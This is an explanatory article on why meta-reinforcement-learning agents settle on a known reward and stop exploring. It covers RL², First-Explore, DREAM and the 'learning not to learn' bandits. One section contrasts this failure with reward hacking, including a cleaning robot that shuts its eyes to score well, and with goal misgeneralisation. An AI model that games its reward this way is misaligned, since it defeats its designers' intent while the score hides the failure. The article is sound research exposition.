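# Meta-learning agents that settle on one reward and stop exploring: causes and detection

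## What a meta-learning agent is and what it means for one to stop exploring

In meta-learning, a branch of machine learning, a system trains on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones of the same kind quickly. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A meta-RL agent must gather its own data on a new task rather than learn from supplied examples, so its training must also shape what it tries. Sometimes training produces an agent that takes the first adequate reward it finds and gathers no further information.

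Suppose an agent gets ten attempts at a maze it has never seen, and the layout stays the same throughout. On the first attempt it finds a reward worth 1, and it returns to that reward on each of the other nine, for a total of 10. Every maze in this family also has a hidden reward worth 3, which takes two attempts to find, and the agent earns nothing on those two. An agent that searched on attempts two and three, then collected the larger reward on the remaining seven, would earn 1 + 0 + 0 + 21 = 22. The first agent navigates well, remembers where it has been and collects a reward on every attempt, but it earns less than half as much because it stopped exploring after it found the smaller reward.

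Fixation is the failure in which an agent repeats one known source of reward, or avoids all risk, when more exploration would raise its total reward. With only three attempts in all, searching would have lost more reward than it gained, so going straight back to the known reward would have been right and would not count as fixation. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) tested agents in mazes where an unvisited spot was more likely to carry a penalty than a prize. Two standard training methods produced agents that avoided the risk by spinning in place, and they earned zero reward.

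### Tasks, episodes and two loops of learning

The vocabulary is fairly settled, and Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definitions. A task is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a rule for choosing the starting state, and a reward function that attaches a number to each step. One particular maze with its prizes is one task. An episode is a single run through the task from a starting state to the end. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode, written G(τ), is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

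G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here τ stands for the trajectory, the full record of states, actions and rewards in that episode.

The task distribution is the family of tasks, with their probabilities, from which training and test tasks are drawn. In most experiments the tasks share their states and actions but differ in where the rewards are or how the environment responds. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook. Kitchens have different layouts, and the pots may be in any cabinet, so a new robot has no information about where they are. But if it was trained in many other kitchens, it can have learned to search a new one well and remember what it finds. The robot's whole time in one kitchen, which may span many episodes, is called a trial.

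A meta-learning agent learns in two loops. The outer loop slowly changes the agent's weights over thousands of tasks. This training produces the inner loop, which is the agent's fast adaptation within a single task. In the maze, the inner loop is whatever process uses a reward found on the first attempt to change the agent's behaviour on the second. Exploration happens in the inner loop, but the outer loop determines whether the agent learns to explore at all. An agent that never explores may therefore be correctly following a learned procedure that doesn't include exploration.

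### How RL² works

Two groups published the same basic design in 2016. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) gave it the name now in use, which refers to using one reinforcement learning algorithm to learn another. The design remains the simplest meta-RL method and a common baseline.

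The agent is a recurrent neural network, whose internal activations carry over from one time step to the next and act as a memory. Each trial begins when the training program draws a task from the distribution and clears that memory. At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks whether the episode has ended. It then updates its activations and outputs probabilities for the next action. When an episode ends, the agent returns to a starting state of the same task with its memory intact. The trial ends after a set number of episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial.

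The right behaviour differs from task to task, and the agent can identify its current task only from its history of actions and rewards, so it has to use that history to score well. Through training, the weights come to hold a learning algorithm, and the activations hold the information that algorithm has extracted about the current task. This happens even though this recipe includes no explicit instruction to learn a new task or explore it.

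Wang and colleagues checked this with bandits, the simplest tasks that involve exploration. A bandit is a row of levers, or arms, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. They trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze its weights and gave it 300 new ones, where it continued to adapt. Its best configurations lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index, the Bayes-optimal method that was their benchmark. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance dropped to chance.

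Duan and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes that it saw only through a camera view, with a randomly placed target and two episodes per maze. In the best run, successful first episodes in small mazes averaged 52.4 steps and successful second episodes 39.1, and the second was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. The agent had learned to look for the target and then use what it found. However, results varied greatly with the random starting weights. Even the good agent sometimes lost track of the target and searched the maze again, which is the opposite error to fixation.

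### Why exploration should appear without a bonus

Many reinforcement learning methods give the agent extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states or add randomness to its choices. RL² should not need either in principle. If the score is the total over the trial, an action is worth its immediate reward plus whatever its information adds later. In the ten-attempt maze, searching for two attempts gives up 2 points but adds 2 points to each of the seven attempts that follow. A policy that maximised the total would search for that reason alone, and would stop once further searching no longer raised it.

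An agent has reason to explore only if it can use the information later. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) states that an agent with no opportunity to retry has no need to explore and should simply take the action it currently rates highest. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) identified three conditions for exploration and removed them one at a time: the task must recur, so that early information stays useful; the agent must have a memory that reaches across episodes; and training must credit early actions with later rewards.

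Their agent was a small language model that they fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action, with no exploration bonus. On their scale, random choice scores 0 and an oracle scores 1. The agent scored 0.704 on three-armed bandits that lasted 30 episodes on average, but 0.043 when each bandit lasted only one episode on average. Cutting its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 brought the score to −0.052. These results support the first two conditions, but the third was only partly supported. With no credit for later episodes, the bandit agent did about as well as before, while in a gridworld, a maze-like board of squares, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the bandit result to a "pseudo-Thompson Sampling effect", in which an agent with little evidence chooses more or less at random and so gathers information even though training doesn't reward it for doing so.

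All the training data in this experiment came from agents that acted at random, so the network saw the rewards of less familiar options whether or not its own policy would have tried them. An RL² agent learns from its own behaviour, so if it stops exploring, it also stops getting evidence that exploring is worthwhile. The experiment is good evidence that maximising reward alone gives an agent a reason to explore, but it doesn't test whether ordinary training would teach an agent to do so.

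### Which episodes count

RL² belongs to cumulative-reward meta-RL. If a trial has n episodes τ₁ to τₙ, the quantity to maximise is the expected sum of their returns, averaged over tasks from the distribution:

J(cumulative) = E[ G(τ₁) + G(τ₂) + … + G(τₙ) ]

The main alternative counts the last episode only:

J(final) = E[ G(τₙ) ]

Beck and colleagues write the meta-learning objective as a single formula with a number K, the "shot", which marks the first episode whose return counts. Every episode counts when K is zero, and raising K gives the agent early episodes in which it can explore without the returns counting.

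The choice of objective determines whether reward missed during a search lowers the agent's score. In the maze, the cumulative objective gives the returning agent 10 and the searching agent 22, which includes two attempts that earned zero. The final-episode objective gives them 1 and 3, and those two attempts no longer count. This removes a pressure against exploring, but it also removes any reason to explore carefully or quickly, and an agent may take risks in the unscored episodes that its owner would not want. A tournament in which every game counts calls for the cumulative objective, while a robot that has an afternoon to learn a kitchen before dinner service could use the final-episode objective.

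*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains language-model agents that look up answers over several attempts, each of which can draw on earlier ones. By default, the reward from every attempt counts. The training program can also set the rewards of chosen exploratory attempts to zero, so that those attempts contribute only through the rewards of later attempts that draw on them.

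### Three failures that look alike

An agent that keeps collecting the same small reward could be the product of three different faults, which call for different repairs.

Reward hacking in the strict sense starts from a wrong reward function. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described it as an objective with an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their cleaning robot, which earns reward for seeing no mess, shuts its eyes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy, the reward the designer actually wrote down. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

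J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that the proxy prefers the policy that is truly worse. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1, and the written reward pays only for the attic. A robot that cleans the attic alone scores 1 on paper and 1 in truth. A robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0 on paper and 2 in truth. The condition is easy to meet: if the agent may choose among all policies, randomised ones included, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank policies identically or one of them values all policies the same.

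That definition concerns what could go wrong with a pair of reward functions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines when a given policy is hacking, by comparing it with a reference policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below what the reference policy achieves. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true aim is short commutes, and the reference policy is typical human driving.

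The maze agent meets neither definition. There is only one reward function, so J₁ and J₂ are the same and no two policies can rank in opposite orders under them. This suggests checking whether the intended behaviour would raise or lower the written score. A robot that opened its eyes would score lower, while a maze agent that started to search properly would go from 10 to 22.

The maze agent is stuck in a poor local optimum. Its reward is correctly specified, but it earns too little of it, and small changes to its policy reduce the total. Searching a little more lowers reward immediately, and raises it later only if the agent also returns reliably to what it finds. Because training proceeds by small changes, the policy stays at this optimum. Norman and Clune call this the "local optimum of failing to explore". Reinforcement learning can settle on inferior policies, which Skalse and colleagues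 mention as a well-known issue distinct from the one they define.

A network can be capable of a better strategy than reinforcement learning finds. In the original RL² work, Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it earned 438.9 on average against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance, so the shortfall came from reinforcement learning rather than the network's capacity. The agent did explore and its shortfall was modest, so this is not a case of fixation, but fixation also arises from training rather than limited capacity.

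An agent can fall short of the optimum without doing harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call performance detrimental only when it is worse than what would have happened with no agent at all. By that standard, the maze agent's performance, at ten points, is suboptimal but not detrimental.

The third fault is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right and the agent does well in training, but the goal it learned is wrong in another environment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still ran competently to the corner and ignored the cheese. They formally define goal misgeneralisation as low reward in the new environment combined with trajectories that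 look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of an unoptimised policy.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) report an experiment that comes very close to fixation. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and had trained beside an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated penalties. As in the maze, the agent did not explore, although its inputs included its own past reward and it could have found the right order by exploring. Unlike a fixated agent, which earns too little even on the tasks it trained on, this agent had earned high reward on its training tasks by following the expert.

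Fixation is usually a poor local optimum, but misgeneralisation or a wrong objective can produce the same behaviour. If every training maze held a single reward, going straight back to it was correct, and an agent that does the same in mazes with more rewards has misgeneralised. If the designer cared about total reward across episodes but scored each episode separately, the objective was wrong.

People still describe fixation as reward-hacking-style, with some justification. In both cases, a locally rewarding behaviour displaces the one the designer intended, and reward keeps reinforcing it. Amodei and colleagues remark that an agent which has found an easy way to high reward "won't be inclined to stop", and the same is true of an agent that has found an easy way to a mediocre reward. In both cases, the score also doesn't show that anything is wrong. An agent that scores a steady 1 per episode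 could be in a maze with nothing better to find or in one with a prize worth three times as much.

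## How training can teach an agent to avoid exploring

Norman and Clune (NeurIPS 2024) trace fixation in cumulative-reward meta-RL to the order in which an agent learns its skills. Exploring only helps an agent that can use what it finds, and no agent can do that when training begins.

### From clumsy exploration to none

In their account, training starts from random weights, so at first the agent can't reliably use information: it may find a good reward and then fail to return to it. In some tasks, exploring therefore earns less reward than playing safe. The outer loop makes actions more likely when higher total rewards follow them, so exploratory actions become rarer. The agent then rarely finds a reward worth returning to, so it never learns to use information, and exploring continues to earn less than playing safe.

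Training can teach an agent to avoid exploring only in tasks with two properties. First, getting the highest expected total reward must require exploratory actions that give up immediate reward. Second, exploring must earn less than not exploring unless the agent then reliably exploits what it finds. Norman and Clune call such tasks deceptive. If exploring gave up no reward, nothing in training would discourage it. Training would also favour exploring from the start if even inconsistent exploitation made up for the lost reward.

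A simplified formula shows how an agent gets stuck. Suppose it explores with probability e, at an immediate cost c. It then has n later chances to use what it found, each worth g if it takes it, and it takes each one with probability p. Compared with never exploring, its expected gain is

gain = e × (npg − c)

Exploring more often raises this only if p is above the break-even point, c/(ng). Getting better at using information also raises it, but the benefit is proportional to e, so it disappears once the agent stops exploring. An agent with e near zero and p below break-even therefore gains nothing from a small change in either, but it might gain a lot from a large change in both.

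Early in training, unprofitable exploration lowers e, but each exploration also gives the agent some practice at using what it finds, which raises p. If p passes break-even before e has fallen too far, exploration becomes profitable and the agent keeps exploring. The same training method could therefore succeed from one set of starting weights and fail from another.

In a deceptive task, the agent gets plenty of feedback, but that feedback steers it away from exploring. This differs from the better-known problem of sparse reward, where an agent rarely receives any reward and so has little to learn from.

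### A bandit with one safe arm

The simplest of Norman and Clune's three tests is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has its own mean reward, drawn anew for each bandit from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its rewards vary randomly around that mean from pull to pull. An unknown arm therefore gives less than the first arm on average. But the best of the nine has a mean reward of about 1.485 on average, and it beats the first arm in about 96% of bandits.

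An agent that pulls only the safe arm collects 50. Suppose that another agent tries each unknown arm once, which earns nothing on average, and has 91 pulls left. If it spent all of them on the best arm, it would earn 91 × 1.485, or about 135. Now suppose it pulls the best arm only a fraction p of the time, and that its other pulls average 0. Exploring beats playing safe if

135p > 50, that is, if p > 0.37

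so the agent has to return to the best arm on more than about 37% of its remaining pulls. An agent that chooses at random does so on 10% of them. Its expected total is only 5, because it hits the safe arm on one pull in ten and averages nothing on the rest. Norman and Clune measured 5.2.

The 37% figure is illustrative. It assumes that one pull is enough to identify the best arm, and noise would raise the true figure. It also depends on which arm the agent pulls when it misses the best one. If the agent always pulled the safe arm in those cases, exploring would be worthwhile from about 5%. An untrained agent doesn't do this, and by the time it has learned to, it may have largely stopped trying the other arms.

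The safe habit is also easier to learn. For a randomly acting agent, every extra pull of the first arm raises the expected total by half a point, whatever else has happened in the trial, so the agent can learn to pull it without using its memory. To benefit from the other arms, it must remember which arm gave a reward, judge whether that reward is better than 0.5, and pull the same arm again. It has to learn all of this while training is already pushing it toward the safe arm.

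Norman and Clune trained RL² five times on this bandit. Four of the runs learned to pull the safe arm every time and scored exactly 50. The average over all five was 56.1, so the remaining run scored about 80. Two hand-designed methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, averaged 116.8 and 123.3. First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, which trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting, averaged 127.7. A player who knew the best arm from the start would average about 149. RL²'s low score is surprising partly because an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained on just one of the individual bandits would soon find its best arm.

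For comparison, the researchers then cut the first arm's reward from 0.5 to 0. An unknown arm now has the same average reward as the known one, so trying it sacrifices no expected reward. On this version RL² averaged 117.9, slightly above UCB's 116.1. It earned less than half as much on the original version, even though that version offers strictly more reward. The researchers searched for good training settings separately for each version, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. This comparison is the paper's cleanest evidence for the proposed cause, because the learning method is the same and the tasks differ only in the first arm's reward.

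The bandit evidence covers only RL², although Norman and Clune also tried two later methods, VariBAD and HyperX. VariBAD learns to infer which task it is in and acts on that inference, while HyperX adds a bonus for unfamiliar states that fades to zero over training. Neither did well on either version of the bandit, even after tuning, so the paper gives no scores for them. Norman and Clune suspect that the continuous range of possible arm rewards caused this, because earlier tests of both methods used small sets of distinct tasks, such as a goal in one of 25 places. Since both methods also did poorly when exploring carries no penalty, their failure on the deceptive version isn't evidence that deception was the cause.

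### Dark rooms with more traps than treasure

The Dark Treasure Rooms are a fairer test of all three methods. Each room is a 9-by-9 grid with eight hidden objects in random places. The agent starts in the centre and has nine steps per episode. At each step it can move to a neighbouring square or stand still. It observes only its own coordinates, so it must step on a square to find out what is there. The objects keep their places and values for ten episodes, and the agent can collect each one once per episode.

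An object's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −4 and 2. The average is −1, so the first visit to an object costs 1 on average. One object in three has a positive value, and those average 1. An agent that returns only to the good ones therefore gains 1/3 per later episode, on average, for every object it has uncovered. After n such returns the expected total from one object is

−1 + n/3

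which breaks even at three returns and is positive after that. An object that the agent finds in the first episode leaves nine episodes for returning, so perfect use of it would bring the total to 2. In terms of the earlier formula, c is 1, g is 1/3 and n is 9, and the agent must take more than a third of its chances.

The gain comes entirely from being selective about which objects to revisit. An agent that revisits objects regardless of what they held loses another point, on average, with each visit. At the start of training, the agent can't yet tell good objects from bad, so the more it moves, the more it loses. An agent that acted at random scored −5.5 over the ten episodes. Standing still scores 0, which is a large and easy improvement.

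RL² and VariBAD made that improvement but did not improve further. Both averaged 0.2 and rarely moved. HyperX averaged −0.2. It moved more, but mostly over squares it had already visited, and it failed to exploit the little it discovered. First-Explore averaged 2.0, so a higher reward was possible. Norman and Clune calculated that an agent that explored perfectly in the first episode and only exploited afterward could average at most 1.78.

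They also ran milder versions of the task by raising the lowest possible value. The table gives the average total over ten episodes for each version.

| Lowest object value | Returns needed to break even | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | First-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| −3.46 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.1 |
| −2.83 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 0 | none | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 |

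When the lowest value is 0, there are no traps, and the first visit to an object gains 1 on average. All three methods then moved about consistently and collected a good total. Their scores rose partly because these rooms held more reward, so it is more useful to compare them with First-Explore in the same rooms. RL² earned 65% as much as First-Explore where there were no traps and 10% as much where the traps were worst. For VariBAD, the figures were 86% and 10%.

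The break-even point alone doesn't seem to fully explain the middle rows. When the lowest value is −2.83, the agent needs to take only slightly more than one chance in nine to break even, yet none of the three methods reached even a fifth of First-Explore's score. The sign of the immediate reward seems to matter more than how demanding the break-even point is. This fits the importance of selectivity, because an agent that isn't selective loses by exploring whenever the average object is bad, however few good returns it would need to recover the loss. The average object is worth exactly zero when the lowest value is −2, but Norman and Clune tested no value between −2.83 and 0, so the results don't show where in that range the three methods begin to explore.

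Removing the traps also changes more than the bandit comparison did. Cutting the safe arm's reward to 0 meant that an agent gave up nothing by exploring, whereas removing the traps meant that exploring earned reward immediately. An agent in a room without traps can do fairly well by entering new squares for the reward they hold, regardless of what it learns. The good scores in the last row are therefore evidence that the methods could handle the grid and remember some of it, but weaker evidence that they had learned to explore for information.

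### A maze where standing still means spinning

Ray Maze is much harder to perceive and move around in. The layout is random, and the agent sees it through 15 rays, each giving the distance to what it hits and whether that is a goal location. Each of the three goal locations has a 30% chance of being a treasure worth 1 and is otherwise a trap worth −1, and the agent can't tell which by looking. Only the first one it enters in an episode counts.

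A first visit loses 0.4 on average, and each later return to a location that proved good adds 0.3 in expectation. Three episodes follow the first, so a visit in the opening episode is worth −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5 to an agent that exploits perfectly. If the agent misses some chances to return and earns nothing in those episodes, the first visit has a positive expected value only if the agent takes more than about 44% of its chances. The best possible policy tries one location in the first episode and, if that was a trap, another in the second. It averages at most 0.64.

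RL² and VariBAD produced the spinning agents, which scored exactly 0 in every evaluation of all five runs. The agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward, so it cannot stand still. HyperX averaged 0.07. Its agents moved little in four of five runs and earned a modest reward in the fifth. First-Explore averaged 0.47, and an agent that acted at random averaged −0.23.

The maze has no version in which exploring carries no penalty, so unlike the bandit, it can't isolate the cause. A learner that found the maze too difficult might also have earned little. But the agents ended above the random score, so they did learn something, namely how to reliably avoid traps. The penalties probably taught them to avoid the goal locations before they could learn which ones to revisit. A maze with the same layout but no penalties at the goals would have tested this directly.

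### Five runs on purpose-built tasks

Norman and Clune designed the three domains to require giving up immediate reward, and they chose the −4 in the treasure rooms so that exploring would need a fair number of successful returns to be worthwhile. This is a reasonable way to test a proposed mechanism. It shows that the failure can happen on tasks simple enough to analyse, but not how often tasks built for other purposes have the same structure.

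Each method had five training runs on each task. If all five fail, the failure can't be a rare accident, but the true failure rate could still be well below 100%. At a failure rate of only 55%, all five runs would fail about one time in twenty. The paper reports p-values below 0.00001 for First-Explore's advantage over every other method. The test it used can't produce a p-value below about 0.008 when comparing five runs with five, so the calculation must have treated individual evaluations as the data points. The p-values therefore support the claim that these particular trained agents differ, but they are much weaker evidence about how a new training run would turn out.

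The methods compared with First-Explore also differed from it in several ways. First-Explore used a transformer and its own training procedure, while the other methods ran on the published VariBAD and HyperX code. It beat them even when exploring was free or profitable, so some of its lead must have other causes. The drop in each method's own performance when the task becomes deceptive is better evidence than the gap between methods.

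Norman and Clune also claim that the older methods fail however long they train. The best support comes from the treasure rooms, where RL² and VariBAD settled near zero almost immediately, and HyperX ended in the same place when its training was ten times longer or ten times shorter. On the bandit, RL² was still improving after ten hours, so Norman and Clune extended its runs to 40 hours, twice what First-Explore received. Most runs still ended on the safe arm. Slow learning is therefore an unlikely explanation, although these results don't rule out success with even longer training.

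### When exploring is free but goes unrewarded

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) made a related argument a few years earlier in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, describing what they call a chicken-and-egg problem. In their setting, each trial opens with an exploration episode whose reward doesn't count, so the agent loses nothing by exploring. In their example, a robot chef in a new kitchen has no reason to look for the ingredients until it knows how to cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work adds that a robot that can't cook will fail to produce a meal whatever it did in the exploration episode. Its later reward is then equally poor after a good search and a bad one, so training doesn't favor the good search.

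This sets c to 0 in the formula, so the gain from exploring is e × npg. Exploring never lowers the total, but it barely raises it while p is close to zero. Unlike Norman and Clune's agents, which are punished for exploring, the robot chef is merely not rewarded for it.

Training can also discourage exploration even when exploring gives up no reward. If the agent earns little reward after an informative episode, the outer loop makes such episodes less likely, and the agent then gets less practice using the information it needs. Liu and colleagues show this with a very small example. In the exploration episode, the agent picks one of several actions, only one of which reveals the task. In the next episode, a single action gives a reward of 1, and the task determines which action that is. They trained a simple version of RL² that keeps a table of estimated values and picks an action at random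 a small fraction of the time.

At first the table gives the revealing action a low value, because the agent hasn't yet learned what to do with the information. The agent therefore tries that action only by chance, about once in 80 trials if it has eight actions and chooses at random one time in ten. The action's value rises above the others only after a great many trials, and learning is fast from then on. Liu and colleagues prove that in this setting their method, DREAM, which trains exploration and exploitation on separate objectives, needs fewer samples to learn to explore, by a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

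More data therefore fixes only one of the two traps. The low value in the table is partly a mistake, and further experience corrects it. In a deceptive task, an agent that can't yet exploit is right to conclude that exploring lowers its return, and more experience will only confirm this until the agent changes how it uses information.

Liu and colleagues' most demanding experiment has elements of both. The agent must collect a key or a block of the right colour, which is shown on a sign on the far side of a barrier. Collecting the right object earns a reward of 1, and collecting the wrong one earns −1. Reading the sign in the exploration episode carries no penalty, but no agent learned to do so when exploration and exploitation were trained together, as in VariBAD. These agents stayed away from all the objects and earned close to 0. With three possible colours, an agent that hasn't read the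 sign would guess wrong two times in three, so it does better to touch nothing, and then it has no use for the sign. The penalty comes from trying to exploit rather than from exploring, but the agents behaved much like those in Ray Maze. Agents trained with DREAM did learn to read the sign. Each method had only three training runs, fewer than in Norman and Clune's tests.

Sources differ on whether ignoring the reward from early episodes is enough to keep an agent exploring. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, notes that standard RL² can collapse into locally greedy behaviour. It states that E-RL², a variant that counts only the final episode's reward, mostly prevents this. Liu and colleagues also tested E-RL², with less encouraging results. It failed to read the sign. In a gridworld where the agent could learn the routes of several buses,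 or touch a map that showed them, E-RL² did neither and scored the same as an agent that doesn't explore. In a cooking task, it checked the fridges only some of the time. Even when exploring carries no penalty, an agent can fail to learn to explore because it is hard to learn how to use what it finds.

### Signs of the failure elsewhere

No one appears to have independently replicated Norman and Clune's three experiments. Other researchers have provided only indirect evidence, from agents they trained for other reasons.

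The largest of these agents is AdA, which learned by meta-RL to adapt to new tasks in a simulated world. Norman and Clune point to a remark by its creators that it always maximised the return of the current episode, not the total over all episodes. They suggest that AdA may struggle to give up reward, and that its success may depend on tasks that never require it to do so, but they didn't test this. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which introduced AdA, compared it on 30 hand-written tasks with a baseline agent trained to do as well as possible on the first attempt. The paper concluded that AdA's ability to adapt had not reduced its first-attempt performance, and counted this in AdA's favour. However, the comparison can't distinguish an agent that never gives up reward for information from a good explorer on tasks where getting information doesn't require giving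 up reward, because both would produce this result.

Rentschler and Roberts come closest to challenging Norman and Clune's account, because their agent learned to explore from reward alone. However, their tasks were not deceptive. None of their bandits had a safe arm with a known, better-than-average payment. In their gridworld, the agent received reward only for reaching the goal, and more for reaching it sooner, so exploring before it knew of any goal put no reward at risk. Norman and Clune's account predicts that exploration can develop under those conditions, and RL² itself explored well once the safe arm stopped paying. Rentschler and Roberts's agent also trained on data from random actions, so it would have kept receiving evidence about other options even if it had stopped choosing to explore. Testing their method on the bandit with the safe arm would show how much this data protects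 the agent.

Research on language models gives mixed evidence on whether training encourages exploration. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) argues that training over many tasks does, in line with the reasoning behind RL². Norman and Clune would agree that the objective favours exploring, but they dispute the assumption that training will produce it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* reports that results on ASearcher, a task that takes many rounds of searching, improved when exploratory attempts earned no reward of their own. That is what one would expect if rewarding those attempts had discouraged exploration, although a better score alone doesn't show whether the agent had been avoiding it.

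Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, come closest to observing the failure. They trained language models on bandits with no safe arm and found that training raised the average reward but made the models more likely than the untrained originals to abandon the best arm early. They attribute this to training data in which exploiting choices far outnumber the few useful exploratory ones, and to the difficulty of crediting an early choice for a later reward. This explanation differs from an untrained agent's inability to exploit, but the two are compatible. Even a bandit without a safe arm starts to resemble the deceptive one partway through a trial, because once the agent has found an arm that gives a fairly high reward, trying any other usually means giving up some reward.

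## When not exploring is the right choice

The cautious behaviour that Norman and Clune's agents learned is sometimes the best available, depending on how likely the alternatives are to be better, how quickly an agent can find out, and how much time it then has to benefit. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out the optimal behaviour for a small bandit and then tested whether meta-learning finds it.

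### A safe arm and an uncertain one

Their bandit has two arms. The safe arm always pays 0. The uncertain arm has a mean reward μ, drawn anew for each bandit from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Each pull of the uncertain arm pays μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ_l. The agent has a lifetime of T pulls. A larger σ_p makes it more likely that the uncertain arm is the better one, and a larger σ_l means the agent needs more pulls to find out.

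Lange and Sprekeler consider plans with two phases. The agent pulls the uncertain arm n times, estimates its mean, and then spends the rest of its life on whichever arm looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

n* = argmaxₙ { −n + E[ (T − n) × μ × p(μ̂ > 0) ] }

Here argmaxₙ means the value of n that makes the expression in braces largest. The term −n is the expected cost of exploring, since each pull of the uncertain arm loses 1 on average. T − n is the number of pulls left afterward. The estimate of μ after exploring is μ̂, and p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that it comes out above zero, in which case the agent stays with the uncertain arm. E is the average over bandits and over the noise in the rewards. The estimate itself is a weighted average of the prior mean, −1, and the average reward r̄ from the n pulls:

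μ̂ = (−1/σ_p² + n r̄/σ_l²) / (1/σ_p² + n/σ_l²)

With noisy rewards or few pulls, the estimate stays close to −1 whatever the agent has seen.

For this bandit, the expected total simplifies to

−n + (T − n) × [ s φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s) ], with s² = nσ_p⁴ / (nσ_p² + σ_l²)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and s is how far the estimate typically moves from −1. (The paper's appendix lists a different variance for μ̂, that of the remaining uncertainty about μ, so its plotted values may differ somewhat from the ones below.)

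Suppose T is 100 and σ_p is 2. The uncertain arm is then better than the safe one in 31% of bandits. The table gives the expected total for different amounts of exploration at three levels of noise. An agent that never explores earns 0 in every case.

| Noise σ_l | 1 pull | 2 pulls | 4 pulls | 9 pulls | 20 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8 | 24.5 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 10.3 |
| 8 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | −2.1 |
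| 40 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −9.0 | −19.9 |

When the noise is 2, exploring clearly increases total reward, and four exploratory pulls are best. They lose 4 on average. The estimate is then above zero in about 29% of bandits, and in those the uncertain arm yields about 1.12 per pull. Averaged over all bandits, the remaining 96 pulls add about 31, for a net total of 26.9.

When the noise is 40, any amount of exploration loses reward, so the agent should never pull the uncertain arm. The arm is just as likely to be better as before, and an agent that knew its mean would gain just as much. But 20 pulls reveal almost nothing, and by the time the agent had learned enough, it would have too few pulls left to benefit. With a lifetime of 10,000 pulls, the agent should spend about 700 exploring the same arm, for an expected total reward of nearly 1,700.

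Lange and Sprekeler identify two reasons for an agent not to learn. The tasks may vary so little that the uncertain arm is almost never better, or the noise may be too great for the agent to learn enough within its lifetime. They find a sharp boundary between the conditions where exploring is worthwhile and those where it isn't. Exploring is worthwhile under a wider range of conditions when the lifetime is longer.

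The formula fixes n in advance. An agent that could stop early after a few very low rewards would do somewhat better, so the formula slightly understates the value of exploring.

### What trained agents do

Lange and Sprekeler then trained RL² agents on many combinations of σ_p and σ_l. The agents received their previous action, previous reward and a clock, but not the standard deviations. To measure exploration, the researchers tested them on bandits where the uncertain arm's mean was always −1. The safe arm was always better in these tests, so every pull of the uncertain arm counted as exploration.

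The agents reproduced both regimes. They tried the uncertain arm and then settled on the better one where the formula favours learning, but otherwise chose the safe arm every time, even in bandits where the other arm was better. The boundary between the regimes moved with the lifetime, as the theory predicts. The networks' internal activity converged to one of two patterns in agents that learned, depending on which arm was better, but seemed to fall into a single pattern in agents that didn't.

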